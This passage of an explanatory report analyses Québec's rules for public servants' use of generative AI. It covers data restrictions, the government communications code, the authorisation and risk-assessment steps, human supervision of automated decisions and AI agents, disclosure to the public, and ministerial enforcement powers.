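The table of uses bans "sensitive" and "strategic" data, but neither word is a label in the classification model, which makes the ban harder to apply. A manager who asks ChatGPT how to announce the closure of an unnamed office may be revealing a plan that the organisation considers strategic, even without pasting in a document. The application guide recommends automatic filters to stop staff from sending confidential information without authorisation. These filters can probably catch a social insurance number,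 but they are unlikely to detect a plan described in someone's own words.

The employee also decides whether the task needs AI at all. The Fonds de recherche du Québec suggests asking whether a use is authorised, useful, safe, credible, well executed and transparent, and doubts that anyone needs a huge AI system to correct an email. It advises readers to check, where possible, what the supplier may do with the data they enter, and to ask their organisation's cybersecurity staff if in doubt. Its advice on data is simpler and stricter than the matrix. It tells readers not to enter personal, confidential or sensitive information, or anything subject to intellectual property, into AI tools, and makes no exception for closed-circuit systems. An employee who follows this advice will stay within the rules on data, but will get little use out of a secure assistant that the employer bought to handle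 protected files.

### Stricter rules for government communications

In government communications, the intended audience matters as well. The Secrétariat à la communication gouvernementale's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative en communication gouvernementale* (Use of generative artificial intelligence in government communications, 2026) binds the ministries and bodies under the government's communications management framework, and the Secrétariat invites other public bodies to follow it. It also applies to partner organisations and most outside suppliers, but advertising and communications agencies are to get their own rules.

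| Use | For audiences inside the public service | For outside audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | Allowed | Allowed |
| Revision and translation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Images and video | Allowed, except for places of interest | Only some visual elements and retouching |
| Synthetic voices | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Music | Allowed | Forbidden |

Staff may use generative AI to write text for strategies, advertisements, social media posts and press releases, as long as a person supervises, checks and edits the result. They may use only tools that their ministry has authorised, and must turn off the training history if the tool allows it. They may not transmit any confidential information. This last condition does not distinguish between public and closed-circuit systems, so on its face it is stricter than the matrix.

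In this field, the code also restricts generative AI to communications departments. Within them, each tool is reserved for the relevant profession, so only graphic designers may use image generators and only translators may use translation tools. A policy analyst who used an authorised tool to shorten an unclassified press release for publication would therefore still break these rules.

The restrictions on images for the public are the most detailed. Staff may not generate a whole visual, infographic or illustration. They may generate an image realistic enough to pass for a photograph only if the team shows that it absolutely needs one and cannot get it any other way. The Secrétariat à la communication gouvernementale must approve these exceptions and may require an expert to check the result, for example when the picture shows an animal in its natural habitat. Staff may not generate images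 of tourist attractions, public buildings or other places of interest, even for internal use, because the tool might misrepresent them. Retouching must not distort an image's content or context.

The code gives support for Québec's photographers, illustrators, performers and musicians as a reason for several of the bans, and data protection explains little of them. Any music in a product for the public must be from Québec. Most of these limits don't apply to internal products, but a synthetic voice still may not imitate an identifiable person, and generated music may not resemble a copyrighted work. The Secrétariat says that treating public and internal products differently balances efficiency, risk and the state's duty to set an example in hiring local talent. It can grant exemptions in public health and safety emergencies, and is still working with the culture ministry on how copyright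 and image rights apply.

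## Who authorises a use and who answers for the result

A public servant needs authorisation from someone in their organisation before using generative AI. The December 2025 instruction lets each public body choose who gives it, but prescribes most of the work that comes before the decision. In the application guide's example, a body wants to automate the processing of citizens' requests. The system will have access to government data, including personal information, so it cannot be a public tool.

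| Step | Duty or recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Document the use case | Duty to assess it through a documented process; the guide advises on the contents | Instruction, articles 3 and 14 |
| Analyse the risks | Duty | Instruction, article 4 |
| Carry out a privacy impact assessment | Duty, even if the body expects no personal information | Instruction, article 4 |
| Obtain a security opinion | Requirement in the guide only | Guide, section 1.2 |
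| Accept the residual risk | Duty | Instruction, article 4 |
| Offer staff training before deployment | Duty | Instruction, article 11 |
| Test for false or biased answers | Duty | Instruction, article 6 |
| Keep reviewing the system | Duty | Instruction, articles 4, 6 and 17 |

### From proposal to launch

The team that wants the assistant starts by writing down the use case. Under the application guide, this should include a general description of the system and its intended use, the reasons for using it and an estimate of the gains. The guide also recommends that public bodies use generative AI to improve their internal processes before they use it to serve the public, if possible. The guide's own example serves the public, so a body that followed this advice would try an internal use first.

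The risk analysis has to be exhaustive. Under article 4 of the December 2025 instruction, the body identifies the risks, documents their main causes and consequences, and decides which to deal with first. It then gives each remedy an owner and a deadline, approves the results and keeps them under review. The ministry supplies tools for analysing product and privacy risks, but bodies must analyse any other risks themselves. The guide mentions the risk that a system may give wrong information about a public service, contrary to the law.

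A public body begins the privacy impact assessment at the design stage and updates it during trials, development and deployment. As the Statement of Principles notes, the access and privacy act (chapter A-2.1) requires an assessment when an AI project involves personal information. The instruction requires one for every generative AI system, even those that do not seem to involve personal information, in which case the assessment can confirm that there is none. Article 4 also ties the assessment to the definition of use cases, so a body that authorises ChatGPT for rewording press releases seems to need one too.

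Only the guide requires a security opinion, while the Statement of Principles gives it as an example. A public body without one would still have to prove that its security measures were adequate, which would probably be more work than getting the opinion.

Article 4 requires the designated authority to accept the residual privacy risk before the work can continue. The guide extends this to the system's overall risk before deployment. Neither document sets a level of risk at which the authority must refuse.

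Article 11 requires the body to offer training before deployment and to include whatever courses the ministry provides. The guide lists three: an introduction to AI in public administration, a course on the opportunities and risks of generative AI, and one on marking government data. Although Article 11 requires the body only to offer training, the guide marks the ministry's courses as compulsory, and the Secrétariat à la communication gouvernementale understands the ministry to require training for anyone who wants to use generative AI.

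Under article 6, the body must test the system before deployment and keep verifying its reliability until it withdraws the system. The tests must include requests likely to produce false or biased answers, and requests the system should not answer. For the assistant, these might be a question about a programme that does not exist and a request for another citizen's file. The guide is inconsistent about testing. It lists these tests among the measures a body "may" apply (translation), and it presents robustness tests as a requirement in one place and a recommendation in another. The instruction ranks above the guide, so testing is mandatory, but the instruction sets no maximum error rate. A body could in principle deploy an assistant as unreliable as the abandoned Données Québec chatbot if the authority accepted the risk.

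After launch, the body must check the system's performance periodically and review how staff use it, to detect problems such as misuse of confidential information quickly. The instruction does not specify how often. The guide suggests a channel for users to report hallucinations (plausible but false answers), biases and other obstacles. It also requires a fallback and a continuity plan in case the system fails.

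### Who carries what

According to the application guide, the head of the organisation approves the governance framework and, with it, the appointment of the people who can authorise a system. The December 2025 instruction requires the organisation to define who can authorise a system but does not specify their rank. One line of the guide implies that the information officer makes the choice. Neither document bars managers from authorising a system that their own team has proposed.

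The guide recommends making one unit clearly responsible for making the organisation's rules known and ensuring that staff follow them. For communications work, the IT department authorises the tools in collaboration with the ministry, and the communications director must ensure that the team follows the rules of the Secrétariat à la communication gouvernementale.

The guide requires public bodies to teach staff why they should systematically verify results and how to judge whether an answer is reliable and relevant. An employee's own duty to check the output therefore comes from the employer's rules. The Secrétariat's rules state this duty more explicitly for communications staff.

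If an employee sends a citizen a false answer from the assistant, the public body is responsible for it under the Statement of Principles. The body cannot pass this responsibility to a supplier, since it must ensure that its suppliers respect the same principles. None of these documents sets out what should happen between the employee and the employer. An employee who had no training, or no time to check, could reasonably complain that the public body had not met its own duties.

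### Human supervision and automated decisions

Article 17 of the December 2025 instruction requires qualified staff to supervise a system in proportion to the potential impact of its decisions and its degree of autonomy. Occasional checks might be enough for a system that only forwards requests to the right office, but if it drafts a refusal of a benefit, an employee should probably read the file before the letter goes out. The instruction has no scale for how much supervision each use needs, so each public body must devise its own.

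The application guide bans automated decisions without human supervision only in its table of uses for public tools, and the instruction contains no equivalent ban for closed-circuit systems. The citizens' assistant would still come under the principle of human supervision in the Statement of Principles. That principle makes a fully automatic refusal hard to defend, although neither the Statement nor the instruction expressly forbids one.

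The access and privacy act regulates such decisions separately. When a public body makes a decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information, it must inform the person affected, according to the law firm Lavery. A fact sheet from the Gouvernement du Québec explains that this notice must come no later than the decision itself, and that the person can make observations to a member of staff. On request, the body must also tell the person:

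- what personal information it used
- the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it
- that the person has the right to have this information corrected, for example if it is inaccurate or incomplete

These rights cover only decisions that are "exclusively" automated, so this part of the act does not apply if an employee actually reviews each of the assistant's proposals. It is less clear whether it applies when an employee approves hundreds of proposals without reading them. The public body might call this human supervision, but the system would in effect be making the decisions.

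Article 15 of the instruction requires any authorised system that affects decisions, predictions or actions concerning citizens or businesses to have mechanisms that ensure clear and unambiguous explanations. This applies even when an employee makes the final decision or the system uses no personal information. According to the Statement, one way to explain a decision is to describe how different inputs would have led to the desired result.

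### The preference for open models

For these uses, article 15 also requires bodies to favour open models where possible. Article 5 requires the same preference when the context demands full traceability and reproducible results, notably in services to the public that involve confidential data. The citizens' assistant would probably fall under both articles.

The December 2025 instruction defines an open model as one with at least some publicly accessible components, such as its code, final parameters or documentation, under terms that let others use, study, modify or redistribute it. Models that meet this definition can differ a great deal. A public body that holds a model's parameters can keep the same version and rerun an old request, which a supplier's online service may not allow. But it cannot tell from the parameters why the model gave a particular answer. An open model therefore helps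 most with reproducing and auditing results, and the body needs other methods to explain a refusal to the person concerned.

### Telling the public

A public body can meet the transparency principle in the Statement of Principles by, for example, putting a visual notice on communications with AI-generated content. Under the Secrétariat à la communication gouvernementale's 2026 rules, however, staff must not formally identify the use of generative AI in communications products until the ministry issues detailed rules on disclosure. The Secrétariat explains that AI is allowed only as an aid in products for outside audiences. Staff must still declare AI-generated visuals, voices and music when they ask the Secrétariat and their own ministry's authorities to approve a product.

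The two sets of rules are compatible if a general notice on a ministry's website is enough, but such a notice does not help someone judge a particular image. The Secrétariat's reason is weakest for the realistic images it can approve as exceptions, because an image that could be mistaken for a photograph could reach the public without a label. The reason also does not cover internal products, for which staff may generate an entire voice or piece of music.

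AI-written text gets even less disclosure, because the requirement to declare AI use in approval requests does not mention such text. If a team drafts a press release with ChatGPT, there might be no record of this outside the team. The application guide recommends documenting the requests staff make and the answers they receive, which would at least leave an internal record.

### When the system can act

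If the citizens' assistant could also change an address in an official register or send the reply itself, a mistake would take effect before anyone had read it. The ministry's 2026 guide to agentic AI therefore calls for stricter controls as autonomy increases, and sets out three steps for authorising an agent:

1. Confirm that the task really needs an agent. An ordinary form, classic automation or an assistant that cannot act may be enough.
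2. Check that a controlled pilot is ready, with defined goals, data, access, costs, supervision and criteria for stopping.
3. Before regular use, validate the pilot's results, obtain approval, train the team and test the return to manual processing.

Human supervision is compulsory when an AI agent changes official data, triggers an action in another system, communicates with a third party or commits spending. It is also compulsory for recommendations that affect a person or organisation, and for ambiguous or contested cases. A person must approve significant actions before the agent carries them out, but reviewing them afterwards can be enough for internal, reversible actions with little impact. The supervisor must have enough information to understand, change or refuse the proposed action. The guide rules out symbolic supervision, such as an employee approving everything without reading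 it.

The logs must make it possible to reconstruct the original request, the sources and tools the agent used, each step, the human approvals and the costs. The organisation must keep the logs where the agent cannot alter them. It must also prevent the agent from widening its own permissions or disabling its safeguards. Staff need to know who can suspend the agent, how to block its access and how to resume the work by hand.

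The body needs the spending cap because an agent that repeats steps or calls many tools can run up unplanned costs. The body can, for example, set the cap per period, user or run, with alerts before the agent reaches it.

Like the application guide, the agentic guide ranks below the binding rules. Some of its measures rest on the Statement of Principles and others do not:

| Measure | Wording in the agentic guide | Related requirement in the Statement |
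|---|---|---|
| Three-step authorisation | Should | None specific |
| Human approval before significant actions | Must | Mechanisms for validation, intervention or stopping |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | Must | Traceable accountability, with no mention of protected logs |
| Stop mechanism | Must | Mechanisms for validation, intervention or stopping |
| Spending cap | Both "must" and "should" | None specific |
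| Organisation responsible for the agent's actions | Stated as a principle | Full responsibility, even for autonomous systems |

A public body could therefore choose another authorisation process, but it could not blame the agent for a wrong payment. The guide is looser than the December 2025 instruction in calling for a privacy impact assessment "when required" (translation). The instruction's general duty should prevail for an agent that runs on generative AI.

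The guide advises against using agents at first for matters involving people's rights, administrative decisions or outside communications, unless the public body adds stronger controls and specialist validation. Its four reference cases are all internal, such as preparing files and sorting requests from staff. An agent that handled citizens' requests would be a poor first pilot by this standard.

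### Verification and penalties

The main enforcement powers are in the governance act, *Gouvernance et gestion des ressources informationnelles* (Governance and management of information resources) (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2022). Section 22.2 of the 1 June 2022 version lets the minister verify whether a public body complies with the act and with the policy directions and application instructions made under it. This power covers the Statement of Principles and the December 2025 instruction. The body must hand over any documents and information that the minister or the appointed inspector considers necessary.

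If the verification finds problems, the minister makes recommendations to the minister responsible for the body. Together they can require corrective measures or place the body under monitoring. They can also recommend that the authority that approves a project suspend or stop it. On the recommendation of the Conseil du trésor (Treasury Board), the responsible minister can withhold or cancel some or all of the body's funding. This serious sanction could hurt the citizens the body serves as much as the managers who broke the rules.

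The act also lets the chief information officer demand an account of any IT project, and the minister order audits when the situation justifies them. Public bodies must audit their compliance with information security obligations every five years, with the first audit due by 10 June 2023. None of these provisions specifically requires an audit of generative AI.

The verification sections of the act set no fine, and neither the December 2025 instruction nor the Statement specifies a penalty for an organisation or an employee. The access and privacy act does have penal provisions, starting at section 158 in the Légis Québec text. Depending on the facts, a public servant who pastes a citizen's medical file into ChatGPT could therefore face consequences under privacy law as well as discipline from the employer.

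It is hard to tell whether anyone has enforced the AI rules. The instruction and the two guides report no audit or compliance results, and the published counts of AI projects include only those that public bodies have declared. The act's verification sections do not require the minister to publish findings, so an inspection could take place without the public knowing. Every five years, the minister must table in the National Assembly a report on the application of the whole act. The first was due in June 2016, so another was due in June 2026, but the act does not require it to cover AI.
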